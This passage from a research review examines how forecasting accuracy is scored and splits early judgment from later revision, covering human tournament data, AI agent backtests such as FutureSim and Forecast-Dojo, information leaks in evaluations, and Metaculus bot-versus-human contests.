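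On average, forecasters' revisions were slightly too small, so making smaller revisions on purpose would be the wrong lesson to draw from this. Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's last forecast as if each revision had been up to 30% smaller or larger. Smaller revisions worsened the average Brier score by up to 4%, while revisions 20% to 30% larger improved it by about 0.3%. About 65% of participants would have done better with larger revisions and 25% with smaller ones.

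That seems to conflict with the excess movement that Augenblick and Rabin found in data from the same project. Atanasov and colleagues also found excess movement, mostly among people who made large revisions. Both results could hold if many people start out too confident and then correct themselves too little. Someone who starts at 0.9 and moves to 0.75 when the evidence supports 0.7 shows excess movement because the forecast has moved back towards 0.5, even though a larger revision would have been better. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

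The link between small revisions and accuracy may also depend on the type of question. In 73% of the tournament's questions that the researchers could classify, timing mattered and the status quo held, usually because the event didn't happen by the deadline. Someone who starts with a low probability on such a question and edges it down will make small revisions and score well. Larger revisions went with clearly worse scores on these questions, by 0.087 standard deviations. On the other questions the figure was 0.028 and not statistically significant, although only 165 people had answered enough of them to be included. The researchers conclude that their results would hold with fewer status-quo outcomes, but these figures support that only weakly.

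### Adjusting for when people forecast

People make their first forecasts on different dates, so a first forecast may be good only because it was made late. *Item-response models*, which psychologists developed for school tests, can adjust for this. They estimate each question's difficulty and each person's ability together, so people can be compared even if they answered different questions.

Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues, in *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments*, let difficulty change with time. They take the probability that a person gave to the actual outcome and convert it to a scale without limits, on which 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes about 1. The model is

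Converted forecast = b₀ + (b₁ − b₀)e^(−b₂t) + λθ + noise

Here t is the number of days left, b₀ is how easy the question is far in advance, b₁ is how easy it is at the end, and b₂ is how quickly it changes between the two. θ is the person's ability, and λ is how much ability matters on that question. If b₀ = 0, b₁ = 1.5 and b₂ = 0.03, a typical forecaster gives the right answer a probability of 0.55 with 80 days left, 0.73 with 30 days left and 0.93 at the end. A forecast of 0.73 is therefore impressive with 80 days left, ordinary with 30 and poor on the last day, and weights that rise or fall over time can't adjust for this.

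The researchers fitted the model to forecasts from 241 people who had answered nearly all of 133 yes/no questions from the first two years of the tournament. All but one of the questions became easier as resolution approached. When the researchers hid 30% of the forecasts, the model explained 43% of the variation in the hidden ones, compared with about 15% for a model with only question effects and 5% for one with only forecaster effects.

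They then estimated some people's ability from ten forecasts and compared it with an estimate from 66 of the same people's other forecasts. The correlation was 0.73 for the item-response estimate, 0.48 for the mean Brier score and 0.59 for a Brier score adjusted for question difficulty but not for timing. The item-response estimate was therefore more consistent, but this doesn't show that it is better at identifying good forecasters, because each measure was compared only with itself.

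Merkle and colleagues acknowledge that their model penalises confident mistakes only lightly. The person with the highest estimated ability often gave probabilities of 0 or 1 and was usually right, while the person with the best Brier score was more cautious. A forecaster who knew about the light penalty would have a reason to exaggerate their confidence. *An IRT forecasting model* (Bo, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) connects item-response estimates to proper scoring rules but does not adjust for when people forecast.

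Adjusting for timing also doesn't separate early judgment from revision. Merkle and colleagues give each person a single ability and attribute changes in a person's forecasts to the question becoming easier. Someone who is excellent early and careless late may get the same ability estimate as someone with the opposite pattern. To distinguish them, the model would need a second ability for each person that matters more as resolution approaches, and enough forecasts at each lead time to estimate it.

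Estimates of ability also depend on what else the model includes. *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* reanalysed the tournament's first two years with item-response models. Once the models controlled for outside influences on people's answers, the apparent benefits of training and teamwork shrank, vanished or reversed. Traits linked to strategic answering also helped distinguish superforecasters from others, which makes it harder to say what made them accurate.

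### Comparing forecasts made at the same moment

A simpler way to adjust for timing is to compare a forecaster with a crowd or market forecast from the same day. If both sides have the same evidence, and it supports a probability of q, the uncertainty q(1 − q) is part of both expected scores and cancels out. With p for the forecaster and c for the crowd, the forecaster's expected lead is

(c − q)² − (p − q)²

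The lead depends only on how far each side is from q. The evaluator doesn't need to know q, because the difference between the two actual Brier scores equals the lead on average.

This comparison also avoids rewarding a bad start. Suppose the crowd's forecast in Case 1 is 0.6 before the news and 0.95 after it. On day 1, A leads the crowd by 0.12 and B trails it by 0.09. On day 8, A trails by 0.04 and B leads by 0.002. B's earlier mistake doesn't affect the day-8 comparison. Reporting the leads by date shows which forecaster was better before the news and which was better after it.

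Sites that run on Cultivate Labs software use such a comparison in their *Accuracy Score*. For each day a person has a standing forecast, the site takes the person's Brier score and subtracts the median score of everyone with a forecast that day. It then adds up the differences and divides by the number of days the question was open. Schuler and colleagues object that a bad forecast adds more to the penalty the longer it stands. In their example of a two-day question that resolves Yes, a person who gives 0.25 on both days gets a penalty of 0.50, while a person who gives 0.25 only on day 2 gets a penalty of 0.25. They wanted the opposite ranking. But the median already reflects how hard each day was, and the first person did worse than the median on both days.

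The harder problem is that two forecasts from the same day may rest on different information. Suppose the crowd's 0.8 is exactly right given the public evidence, but one person has already seen the news that will move the probability to 0.99 or 0.01. That person has an expected lead of 0.15, entirely from seeing the news first. By the martingale identity, this lead equals the average squared difference between the two forecasts. A market can have the same advantage over an individual if some of its traders have private information.

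More information doesn't guarantee a better score, though. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who co-led the project, comparing it with a prediction market inside the US intelligence community. The project's forecasts were 25% to 30% more accurate, even though the market's professional analysts had classified information. If that information helped the analysts at all, the scores understate how much better the project was at using what it knew. Measuring that difference would require giving both sides the same evidence on the same date.

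## What do controlled tests show about early judgment and updating in AI agents?

A *backtest* replays past news, so it can give every forecaster the same evidence on the same date. The evaluator takes an AI model whose training data end before a certain day, shows it only the articles published up to each later day, and scores its forecasts against outcomes the evaluator already knows. The evaluator doesn't have to wait for events and can repeat the test with one thing changed, such as the starting forecasts or the supply of news.

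### A replay of three months of news

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, May 2026) tests *agents*, which are language models combined with software, called a *harness*, that lets them search, run programs and keep notes. It replays the news day by day, starting on December 24, 2025, with 330 open questions that resolve between January 1 and March 28, 2026. An agent begins with an archive of 7.12 million news articles and receives about 244,000 more as the days pass. Each day it can search the archive and submit or change forecasts on any open question before moving to the next day. It learns the answers as questions resolve, but nobody tells it which questions to revisit.

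The designers generated the questions from Al Jazeera reports and discarded any that models could already answer before the replay began. One discarded question asked which country a regional health agency would review alongside the United States in April 2026 over its measles status. A model with web search judged that public evidence had pointed to Mexico since November 2025. This filter keeps models from getting credit for foresight when the answer was already public. But the designers also removed questions that models could answer confidently from material up to June 2025, which may have excluded some that good judgment could settle unusually early. The remaining 330 questions are hard. On 229 of them, none of the four best models finished with the right top answer in the designers' own harness.

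In a sample forecast on the *FutureSim* project page, OpenAI's GPT 5.5 gave Balendra Shah a 0.34 chance of becoming Nepal's prime minister and a combined 0.43 to four other people. Shah got the job, so the forecast scores 0.51 on the replay's Brier skill score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the score for not forecasting.

### First forecasts and later ones

The designers score each agent's standing forecasts on all 330 questions for every simulated day. When a question resolves, its final score stays in the average. The day 0 score therefore measures first judgment, made 8 to 94 days before resolution, and the last day's score measures the final forecast on each question. The difference between the two scores is the gain from revision, plus the effect of any first forecasts the agent submitted late.

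GPT 5.5 had the best first forecasts and was the only one of five models whose Brier skill score started above zero. It kept improving, and by the end its top answer was right on about 25% of the questions. Claude Opus 4.6 started lower and improved. DeepSeek V4 Pro started badly but revised almost every forecast and improved a lot. GLM 5.1 revised its forecasts the least. Qwen3.6 Plus forecast only 36.7% of the questions, and its score fell during the replay because it grew more confident in forecasts it had already made.

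The negative scores on day 0 indicate overconfidence, not just ignorance, since an agent with correct beliefs never expects to score below zero. Suppose an agent names one answer per question with probability p and is right a fraction a of the time. Then

Expected Brier skill score = 2ap − p²

An agent's expected score is negative whenever the probability it claims (p) is more than twice its accuracy (a). An agent that is right 15% of the time has an expected score of −0.10 if it always claims 50%, and +0.02 if it claims 15%. Most of these models could therefore have made better first forecasts without knowing more about the world.

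The harness also affected how readily agents revised their forecasts. In early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models submitted forecasts on the first day and then skipped through the remaining days, so the designers added prompts that encouraged them to update. The designers also built their own harness, with structured notes and a daily routine. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3.6 Plus improved over time only in that harness, where all the models that started with scores below zero finished above zero. A poor revision record may therefore reflect the harness as much as the model.

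### The same bad start for every agent

Agents with bad first forecasts have more to correct, so Goel and colleagues gave every agent the same starting forecasts, taken from Qwen3.6 Plus, the weakest model. Any later differences between the agents had to come from how they revised those forecasts.

GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro improved by similar amounts. GLM 5.1 improved less, and Qwen3.6 Plus barely improved. No agent got back to zero, the score for not forecasting, although each could see its forecasts earning negative scores as questions resolved.

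Lack of evidence can't explain this result, because GPT 5.5's own day 0 forecasts scored above zero using the same archive. It could have solved most of the problem on the first day by discarding what it had inherited. Goel and colleagues conclude that the agents were *anchored*, meaning they stayed too close to an initial number.

Anchoring is probably part of the explanation, but the agents were also following instructions. The designers used their own harness in this experiment, and its prompt tells agents not to "re-predict questions from scratch" unless they find specific new evidence, and to skip questions where there is none. This is bad advice for an agent that has inherited someone else's mistakes, though it is good advice for one that trusts its old forecasts. Repeating the experiment without those lines would show how much of the failure came from anchoring and how much from following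 the prompt.

The agents did much better on the 46 questions that every model revised at least once. Scores on those questions rose very quickly, presumably because strong evidence had prompted all the models to revise their forecasts. The models' ranking did not change. So when agents updated a forecast after clear news, they usually moved it in the right direction, and much of their lost score came from forecasts they did not update.

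### What the news was worth

Another set of experiments changed the evidence that GPT 5.5 received and the way the designers asked for forecasts.

| What GPT 5.5 had | Correct top answers |
|---|---|
| News arriving daily, with its own earlier forecasts | 24.8% |
| No articles after day 0, with its own earlier forecasts | 17.9% |
| All news up to one day before resolution, each question asked afresh | 31.2% |

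The runs with daily news and frozen news differ only in whether new articles kept arriving, so the gap of 6.9 percentage points, or about 23 questions, is what GPT 5.5 gained from those articles. Thinking longer about the old articles did not make up for the missing ones. With the archive frozen, the agent kept revising its forecasts, became more and more confident, and ended with a negative Brier skill score. These revisions are a clear case of excess movement, because a forecaster who receives almost no new evidence should hardly change their forecasts.

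Asking afresh one day before resolution measures a first forecast at a lead time of one day, not early judgment or revision. The result does show that the agent in the daily replay missed answers it was capable of finding. But when asked afresh, GPT 5.5 had no earlier forecasts to anchor on and also handled one question at a time, so the experiment can't show whether anchoring or divided attention caused the 6.4-point loss.

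GPT 5.5's top answers were much more accurate when it didn't update step by step, but its Brier skill score was no better than in the daily replay. Goel and colleagues attribute this to how the agent spread its probabilities over the possible answers. By the formula above, for example, an agent that is right 24.8% of the time and gives its answers a probability of 30% would have an expected score of 0.059, while one that is right 31.2% of the time but gives them 60% would have an expected score of only 0.014.

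The designers did not ask GPT 5.5 about each question separately on day 0. That would have shown how good its early judgment is when it doesn't have to handle 330 questions at once.

One test compared some of GPT 5.5's forecasts with prices on Polymarket, a prediction market. GPT 5.5 was ahead of the market on the Super Bowl and Portugal's presidential runoff, but far behind it on the Grammy awards and a British by-election. On Nepal's prime minister, it moved with the market but slightly later, partly because the archive contained no social media posts. These are only a handful of questions, and anyone who forecasts on many markets will sometimes be ahead.

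### Fixed dates for newer models

Newer models have replaced the ones in FutureSim. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) covers twelve models, including the later GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on 230 Polymarket events from March to May 2026. It does not repeat the shared-start experiment, but it separates judgment from revision in another way.

FutureSim lets agents decide when to revise, whereas Forecast-Dojo sets the dates. An event with n eligible days, not counting the last two before it closes, gets about √n forecast dates, with at least three and at most ten. An event with 25 eligible days gets five. Forecast-Dojo divides the eligible days into equal blocks, one per forecast date, and picks a day from each, favouring days when the market price moved sharply or many news articles appeared.

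Each model ran in two modes. In one, it started from scratch on every date, making each new judgment at a shorter lead time. In the other, it received a notebook with its previous assessment and evidence, and could revise that assessment. Comparing the two modes shows the effect of carrying an earlier view forward. The table shows averages over the twelve models, with Brier scores in the doubled form.

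| | First third of dates | Last third | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research tools, no notebook | 0.670 | 0.606 | 0.064 |
| Research tools and notebook | 0.671 | 0.612 | 0.059 |
| Market price | 0.597 | 0.438 | 0.159 |

Without research tools, the models stayed near 0.769 throughout, about what they would have scored by giving every answer the same probability.

The notebook cut research costs but made little difference to accuracy, helping six models and hurting the other six. These results therefore offer little sign of the anchoring seen in FutureSim. The results may differ because Forecast-Dojo requires agents to make a new forecast on a particular event at every date, while agents in FutureSim can neglect a question for weeks. If so, the main weakness of current agents is failing to revisit old forecasts, not refusing to change them once they do. But the two tests also use different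 models and questions, so this is only a plausible reading.

The average score improved by 0.071 from one date to the next in the quarter of intervals with the most new evidence, and by 0.007 in the quarter with the least. Models that recorded more new evidence in their notebooks tended to improve more, with a rank correlation of 0.74. The correlation between number of searches and improvement was only 0.31. These correlations cover only twelve models, but they suggest that noticing relevant news matters more than searching often.

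The market was ahead from the start, and its lead over models without a notebook grew from 0.073 to 0.168. The models didn't see its prices. Traders may have had information that was missing from the archive, and two design choices also help the market. The chosen dates favour days when the price had just reacted to something. One filter also keeps events whose price drifted towards the eventual outcome or moved a lot in either direction, so some of the market's improvement comes from how events were selected. But that filter and a related one removed only 45 of 423 candidate events, so they can't explain much of the gap.

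### Lead time in live tests

Live tests use questions that nobody can answer yet. In Prophet Arena, the test by Yang and colleagues, models forecast each event several times, each time halfway between the previous forecast and the event's closing time (for example, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 days before closing). All models receive the same news summaries and market prices each time, but not their own earlier forecasts. The test therefore measures fresh judgment at several lead times. It doesn't measure how well models revise their forecasts, although plotting the scores against time can give that impression.

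In Prophet Arena, several models forecast better than the market early and worse late, whereas in Forecast-Dojo the market was ahead at every stage. The results most likely differ because Prophet Arena shows models the market price, and improving on the crowd's judgment is easier than forming an equally good view alone. The models in Prophet Arena also tended to give less extreme probabilities than the market, which would help if early prices are overconfident but hurt once traders are rightly almost certain. Consistent with this explanation, the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies was 0.069 for the market and 0.042 for GPT-5, which had the best Brier score of the five models that Yang and colleagues highlight.

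Yang and colleagues leave out forecasts from the last three hours, which mainly reflect access to breaking news. On the remaining forecasts, GPT-5's overall Brier score was 0.184 and the market's was 0.187, each with a margin of error of 0.006. GPT-5's early lead and late deficit roughly cancel out, so the overall score doesn't show the pattern needed to tell foresight from quick correction. About three quarters of the events were in sports, which may limit how far the pattern applies to world affairs.

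ForecastBench collects forecasts in rounds, each at a set time, and doesn't follow a standing forecast from day to day. It therefore measures judgment at given lead times but doesn't score how well forecasters revise between them. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the benchmark takes some questions from forecasting platforms and generates others from databases of, for example, share prices and armed conflicts. It samples new rounds on a rolling basis and adjusts scores for difficulty so that entrants from different rounds can be compared.

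*Forecast-Dojo* points out that no live test can be repeated under the same conditions for a model released later. To compare old and new models on identical evidence, an evaluator needs to replay the evidence from the earlier period.

### Comparing revisions with a crowd's

EvolveCast measures only how models revise their forecasts. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) paired yes/no questions from Metaculus with related news items, producing 1,613 pairs. They took a new comment on a question as a sign that something had happened, and searched for matching news from the week before. A model forecast the question as of its opening date, then again when given the headline and the later date. The researchers compared the change in its forecast with the change in the Metaculus crowd's forecast over the same period.

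The researchers conclude that models often move in the right direction but much too little. Their results only weakly support the claim about direction. They classed each change as up, down or unchanged, so random guessing would match the crowd a third of the time. Judged by their stated probabilities, the best of six models matched the crowd 35% of the time, and four did worse than guessing. The models answered on a scale from 1 to 10, which is too coarse to show the small shifts that crowds often make. When the researchers asked directly whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all, the best model matched the crowd 49% of the time. The larger models generally did worse when shown all the news since the question opened instead of only the latest item.

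All six models were small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so the results are weak evidence about the much larger models in FutureSim or Forecast-Dojo.

EvolveCast also has a deeper limit. It measures agreement with a crowd's revisions rather than accuracy, so it can penalize a model whose early judgment was better. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.75 on the first day and 0.8 after some news. The crowd moves from 0.5 to 0.8, while the model moves from 0.75 to 0.8. EvolveCast would record a serious failure to respond because the model revised by only 0.05 against the crowd's 0.30, even though the model's first forecast was more accurate and its second was equally accurate.

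Yuan and colleagues scored models against the crowd's forecast instead of the outcome because they didn't want to penalise a model for being reasonably uncertain. That can happen on a single question, but over many questions a strictly proper score gives the best expected result to a model that reports its actual uncertainty. The outcome is therefore a fair standard, though a noisier one. Reporting both scores would show when a model disagreed with the crowd and was right.

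Other tests also don't consistently show that language models update too little. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), a model playing repeated games made updates of about the right size at first, but they became too small as play continued. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) finds that models read more into new laboratory data than a rational agent would. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) reports that advanced agents often overstate evidence and change their probabilities without enough support. How a model updates seems to depend on the task, the length of the interaction and the form of the evidence, so a prompt that only urges more revision could easily do harm. *AlphaBet*'s instructions are more careful and treat an unchanged forecast as valid if it is justified.

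### Leaks that look like foresight

A *leak* is information from after the forecast date that reaches the forecaster. It makes first forecasts accurate and later revisions unnecessary, so the forecaster's record looks the same as one produced by good early judgment.

A few leaked answers are enough to mislead an evaluator. Suppose the answers to 10% of the yes/no questions in a test leak. A model with no other information forecasts 0.5 on the rest and is almost certain of the right answer on the leaked ones. Its mean Brier score on the first day is about 0.225 instead of 0.25. To score 0.225 without leaks, a model would have to separate questions with a 66% chance of Yes from those with a 34% chance, which would be a useful amount of early insight. On the last day, when public news has settled the answers, the leak no longer improves the score. Scores that give early days more weight therefore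 reward leaks most.

Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, distinguish leaks through the evidence from leaks through the model's training data. FutureSim's designers found a leak of the first kind when they tried a commercial search service. One question was which country the silver medallist in the women's downhill at the 2026 Winter Olympics would represent. On the simulated date of January 30, an agent searched for the favourites and limited the results to January. The service returned a fan-run encyclopedia page dated January 9 that listed all three medallists, with Emma Aicher of Germany second. Someone had evidently updated the page after the race, but its date had not changed. An agent that answered "Germany" that day would have seemed to foresee the result more than a week ahead.

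Goel and colleagues therefore switched to stored copies of news articles and cut the agents off from the internet. They also chose a search model that had finished training in mid-2025, because a search engine can leak later information through its rankings as well as its pages. Paleka, Goel and colleagues give an example in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 gives prominent results about the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only during the pandemic. Although each page may be old, a forecaster can infer from its ranking what will matter later.

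Filtering live search results reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. *OracleProto* (2026) describes an audit of 10,000 search results that had passed such a filter, of which 137 (1.37%) still stated facts from after the cutoff. If leaks were spread at random, an agent that read 50 results would see at least one about half the time. Not every leaked fact would answer the question being forecast, but over a long replay some will. Frozen archives are safer, and FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, uses one for its set of 2,386 resolved questions.

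### What a model may already know

Leaks through training data are harder to rule out, because developers' stated cutoff dates are not guarantees. Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 by asking for the date that year when the American and Chinese presidents met. At first it identified no meeting. When the prompt gave its cutoff as November, it produced the correct date, November 15. They concede that this might have been a guess, since newspapers in October had discussed a possible visit. They recommend testing only on events from at least a few months after the stated cutoff, or from after the model's release.

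Forecast-Dojo doesn't leave such a gap for every model. GPT-5.6 Sol has a stated cutoff of February 16, 2026, and the test events begin on March 1. It has the best score of the twelve models without research tools, 0.650, compared with 0.698 for GPT-5.5. Its lead could reflect better judgment, more recent but legitimate knowledge, or leaked outcomes. On average, the twelve models did about as well as guessing, which suggests that leakage was not widespread but doesn't rule it out for any one model.

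*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) tries to measure how much, on average, a backtest understates the error a model would have without leaks. Its method accounts for how far each question's resolution date is from the training cutoff, and can adjust for difficulty using crowd forecasts made at the time. The main complication is that even without leaks, a model should do better on events close to its cutoff because its knowledge is fresher.

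Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't reliably work. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) argues that such instructions fail because models can't reliably judge when they learned something. This matters for EvolveCast, which tells its models to use only information up to a given date and whose models have undisclosed cutoffs. Yuan and colleagues argue that measuring the change between two forecasts largely cancels out anything the model already knew. But it does so only in part, because a model that knows the outcome will start near the right answer and barely move, and EvolveCast will count it as unresponsive.

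### When the question gives away the answer

The choice of questions can also leak answers. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who knows that the test takes place in 2025 and includes only resolved questions can deduce that the answer is No, because a Yes was impossible before 2026. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% in another. The remedy is to use only questions that could have resolved to any of their possible answers by the time of the test.

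FutureSim's questions carry a similar hint because they are written from news reports, which mostly cover things that happened. DeepSeek V4 Pro often gave some probability to answers such as "no new appointment" and lost points for it, though this would often be a sensible hedge in real life. In the replay, an agent that guessed where the questions came from could give such answers no probability and appear to have foreseen the appointment.

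Even in a test without leaks, one lucky guess can look like widespread foresight. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster in 2023 who picks a winner for the next American presidential election and bases every other political forecast on that choice. Half the time, the pick will be right and dozens of early forecasts will look brilliant. FutureSim's 330 questions all come from the same three months, and about half concern international politics or war, so they may amount to far fewer than 330 independent tests of judgment.

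A simulated world avoids several of these problems. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer players build civilisations. The designers can replay a saved game many times and count how often an event happens to get a close estimate of q, its probability, which no one can observe for real events. They could then measure a forecaster's own error, (p − q)², at every lead time without needing many outcomes to average out luck. So far, their models forecast from a single report on the game. The designers list as future work a version with several reports, in which models would have to update as evidence accumulates.

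## Do AI systems score in live tournaments through foresight or frequent updating?

Answers can't leak into forecasts in a live tournament because nobody knows them yet. But a bot may rank highly because it judges well early or because it revises often, depending on what the rules reward. Two Metaculus competitions treat revisions in opposite ways. The FutureEval bot tournaments score each forecast at a single moment, while the Metaculus Cup, open to both bots and people, averages scores over time.

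### One moment or a daily average

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a season, run from January 7 to April 15, 2026, in which a new question opened every two hours and closed after 90 minutes. Only the forecast standing at the close counted. A bot could revise its forecast before then, but little news arrives in 90 minutes, and Metaculus tells bot makers that these tournaments "do not require updating". The questions were about later events that would resolve between January and May, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter.

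Ten Metaculus Pro Forecasters, chosen for their track records, answered 99 of the 297 scored questions. They had three days for each question, and the bots forecast during the last 90 minutes of that period, so both groups' forecasts counted at the same moment.

The Metaculus Cup runs three times a year, for four months each time. Metaculus said in its launch announcement that new questions would open every Monday, many would close early and some might stay open for the whole tournament. Prizes depend on time-averaged scores, and Metaculus advises entrants on the Cup's page to update their forecasts as new data emerge. It ranks entrants by the sum of their Peer scores, which compare each forecast with everyone else's, and skipped questions add nothing. Prize money is proportional to the square of that sum, so someone with twice the points gets four times the money. Bots appear in the rankings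 but can't win Cup prizes.

| | FutureEval, spring 2026 | Metaculus Cup |
|---|---|---|
| Questions stay open for | 90 minutes (bots), 3 days (Pros) | Up to four months |
| What counts | The forecast standing at the close | The average over the scheduled open period |
| Effect of a revision | None after the close | Counts for as long as it stands |
| Human opponents | Ten selected Pros | Anyone who enters |

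### Near parity on single forecasts

Metaculus compares a team of the ten best bots with the team of Pros. It chooses the bots by their scores on questions the Pros didn't answer. On a yes/no question each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts, and the bots' score is

Head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability for the actual outcome / Pro team's probability for it)

A score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, and a score of −1.25 means about 1% less. Wilson (2026) reports the latest season in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The summer interval in the table is calculated from Wilson's p-value.

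| Season | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The bots clearly caught up between mid-2025 and spring 2026. The change from spring to summer could easily be chance (p = 0.784). The summer gap has a two-sided p-value of 0.935, so it is no evidence that the Pros were better. It doesn't prove equality either, because a Pro lead of six points would also fit the data.

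Individual Pros still do better than individual bots, though less often than before. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in spring, and four of the ten did in summer.

Frequent updating can't explain the bots' improvement, because the tournament format has never rewarded it. Even in an early season, when Metaculus kept questions open for 24 hours, it counted only the forecast in place when each question closed. Better models and better software around them are more likely causes. The ten highest-placed outside bot makers who answered Metaculus' spring survey all used GPT-5.2 or a later version.

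This is good evidence that bots can judge a question well in their first forecast, but weaker evidence of foresight, because that forecast can come after the decisive news. The bots may also have had slightly fresher news than some Pros, since they had read two more days of it than a Pro who answered on the first day and didn't return.

Scores by lead time would show how much frequent updating matters, but Metaculus's full spring analysis breaks the results down by question type instead. The bots trailed by 2.51 points on yes/no questions and 5.02 on multiple-choice questions, and led by 3.47 on numerical ones, all from small samples.

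### Bots in the Cup

Bots have also reached the top places in the Cup. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that the AI forecasting company Preseen came third in the spring 2026 Cup. On August 20, with the summer Cup still under way, bots held five of the top ten places, including first. De Neufville works with Preseen, but warns that these are "more like exhibition results" than results from strict head-to-head contests.

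Metaculus also enters simple bots, which run a standard prompt on a commercial model. According to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus' analyses, one of them placed 33rd among 1,130 entrants in the spring Cup. Only 54 entrants had forecast more than 75% of the questions, and the bot was also 33rd among those, so everyone who finished ahead of it had forecast more than 75% too. The same was true in the two previous Cups, where Metaculus' bot came 37th and 23rd in both rankings. A high place seems to take persistence as well as accuracy, and a bot can keep forecasting with very little effort.

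De Neufville gives two examples of that persistence. Preseen's agent monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans for one Cup question, and read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for another. Few people would do either as a hobby, and both are ways of finding telling evidence soon after it appears.

Preseen placed higher in the Cup than in FutureEval, as one would expect if updating helped. In the season when it came third in the Cup, its two FutureEval bots placed 11th and 15th in a joint ranking with the ten Pros, behind nine of them. But the opponents were different, since FutureEval's Pros are hand-picked and the Cup is open to anyone, so this comparison can't show whether updating made the difference. The Cup's human entrants may also have used AI, since Metaculus's general competition rules allow AI tools as long as the final forecasts reflect the entrants'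 own decisions.

### How much revising is worth without any news

On questions with a deadline, a forecaster can improve its score by revising its forecast even if nothing happens. Suppose an event has the same small chance of occurring every day, giving a 20% chance that it occurs within 100 days. If it hasn't occurred by day 50, the correct probability has fallen to about 11%, because only half the time remains.

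A person starts with the correct forecast of 0.2 and never revises it. A bot starts at 0.3 because it overestimates the daily risk, but it lowers its forecast every day as the deadline approaches. The table shows how much each forecaster's own errors add to the expected Brier score, averaged over the scheduled 100 days, with days after an early close counted as zero.

| | Day 1 | Average over 100 days |
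|---|---|---|
| Person, never revises | 0 | 0.0106 |
| Bot, revises daily | 0.0100 | 0.0037 |
| Person, revises after days 25, 50 and 75 | 0 | 0.0007 |

The bot has the better average score, although its judgment was worse and its only new information was the date. Three revisions would put the person well ahead. On a question like this one, abandoning a forecast hurts the score a lot, while revising daily instead of monthly helps only a little. Daily revision matters more when there is sudden news, because the bot may react within hours and the person may not react until the next monthly visit.

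### Should a daily updater's better average count?

Forecasters were arguing online about whether time-averaged scores reward foresight or frequent updating well before bots joined the tournaments. Critics of the time average say it doesn't tell someone hiring a forecaster how far to trust a forecast on the day it is made. One candidate's score for a given day may come from a new forecast that accounts for a surprising poll, while another's comes from a forecast made three weeks earlier. If the second candidate merely lacked the motivation to update, the employer could fix that by paying them. The critics would compare the two only on days when both made a new forecast.

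Defenders of this scoring reply that users need timely opinions. Someone who looks up a probability on a random day gets each forecaster's latest forecast, however old it is, and should trust the daily updater's more. Their example is someone trying to find out whether a new disease is airborne, who may have to choose between a review of the research from several months ago, an expert's opinion from two weeks ago, a market that closed last week and one forecaster's view today. In such a case, a lower score for a stale forecast reflects a real defect.

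One defender had nonetheless experienced the unfairness personally. This forecaster had climbed the Metaculus rankings while updating several times a week, then slipped after cutting back to once every three to six weeks, despite feeling more knowledgeable.

Another participant argued that frequency shouldn't affect the expected score if people forecast at random moments. This is true only if the site ignores the days before the first forecast, so that the advantage of starting late offsets the harm from an outdated forecast. Forecaster B from Case 1, who says 0.5 for seven days and 0.99 for the last three, averages 0.175. Someone with the same views who forecasts only once, on a random day, has a 70% chance of scoring 0.25 and a 30% chance of scoring 0.0001, which also averages 0.175. In the Cup, however, the days before the first forecast count as zeros, and someone who forecasts on opening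 day and never returns has no late start to offset the outdated forecast.

The defenders have the better case on usefulness, particularly for bots. A company that deploys a forecasting bot can have it revise every day, so its users will get the fresh forecasts that the average rewards. The critics are right that the average is poor evidence of judgment, because when unpaid people compete with software, it partly measures how much free time the people have.

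A proposal from the same debate would remove some of the conflict by letting forecasters submit a path instead of a single number, such as a probability that falls steadily until the deadline. The person in the 100-day example could then enter the correct path on the first day and have no error, without ever updating it. The remaining reward for revising would go to people who responded to news.

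### The missing comparison

Metaculus' spring analysis gives no revision counts or first-forecast scores for bots or people, and de Neufville's account of the Cups gives only places and points. These results therefore don't show how much of the bots' success in the Cup comes from early judgment.

Metaculus could find out from its timestamped records. For questions that both bots and people answered early, it could compare the forecasts standing at the same early moment, then recalculate the averages as if nobody had revised after that. It could also delete some of the bots' revisions so that the bots updated no more often than the people did.

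If the bots led at the early moment, that would be evidence of foresight. If they led only in the full average and lost that lead when their extra revisions were removed, the explanation would be frequent updating. If they were level at the start but ahead at an equal number of revisions, that would suggest that they use new evidence better.

Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (2026) ranks people and bots by early forecasts alone, using a snapshot of all forecasts standing on January 17. Entrants could keep updating throughout the year, but their revisions had no effect on the contest. Comparing the same bots' ranks in this contest and in the Cup would be informative if enough of them entered both.

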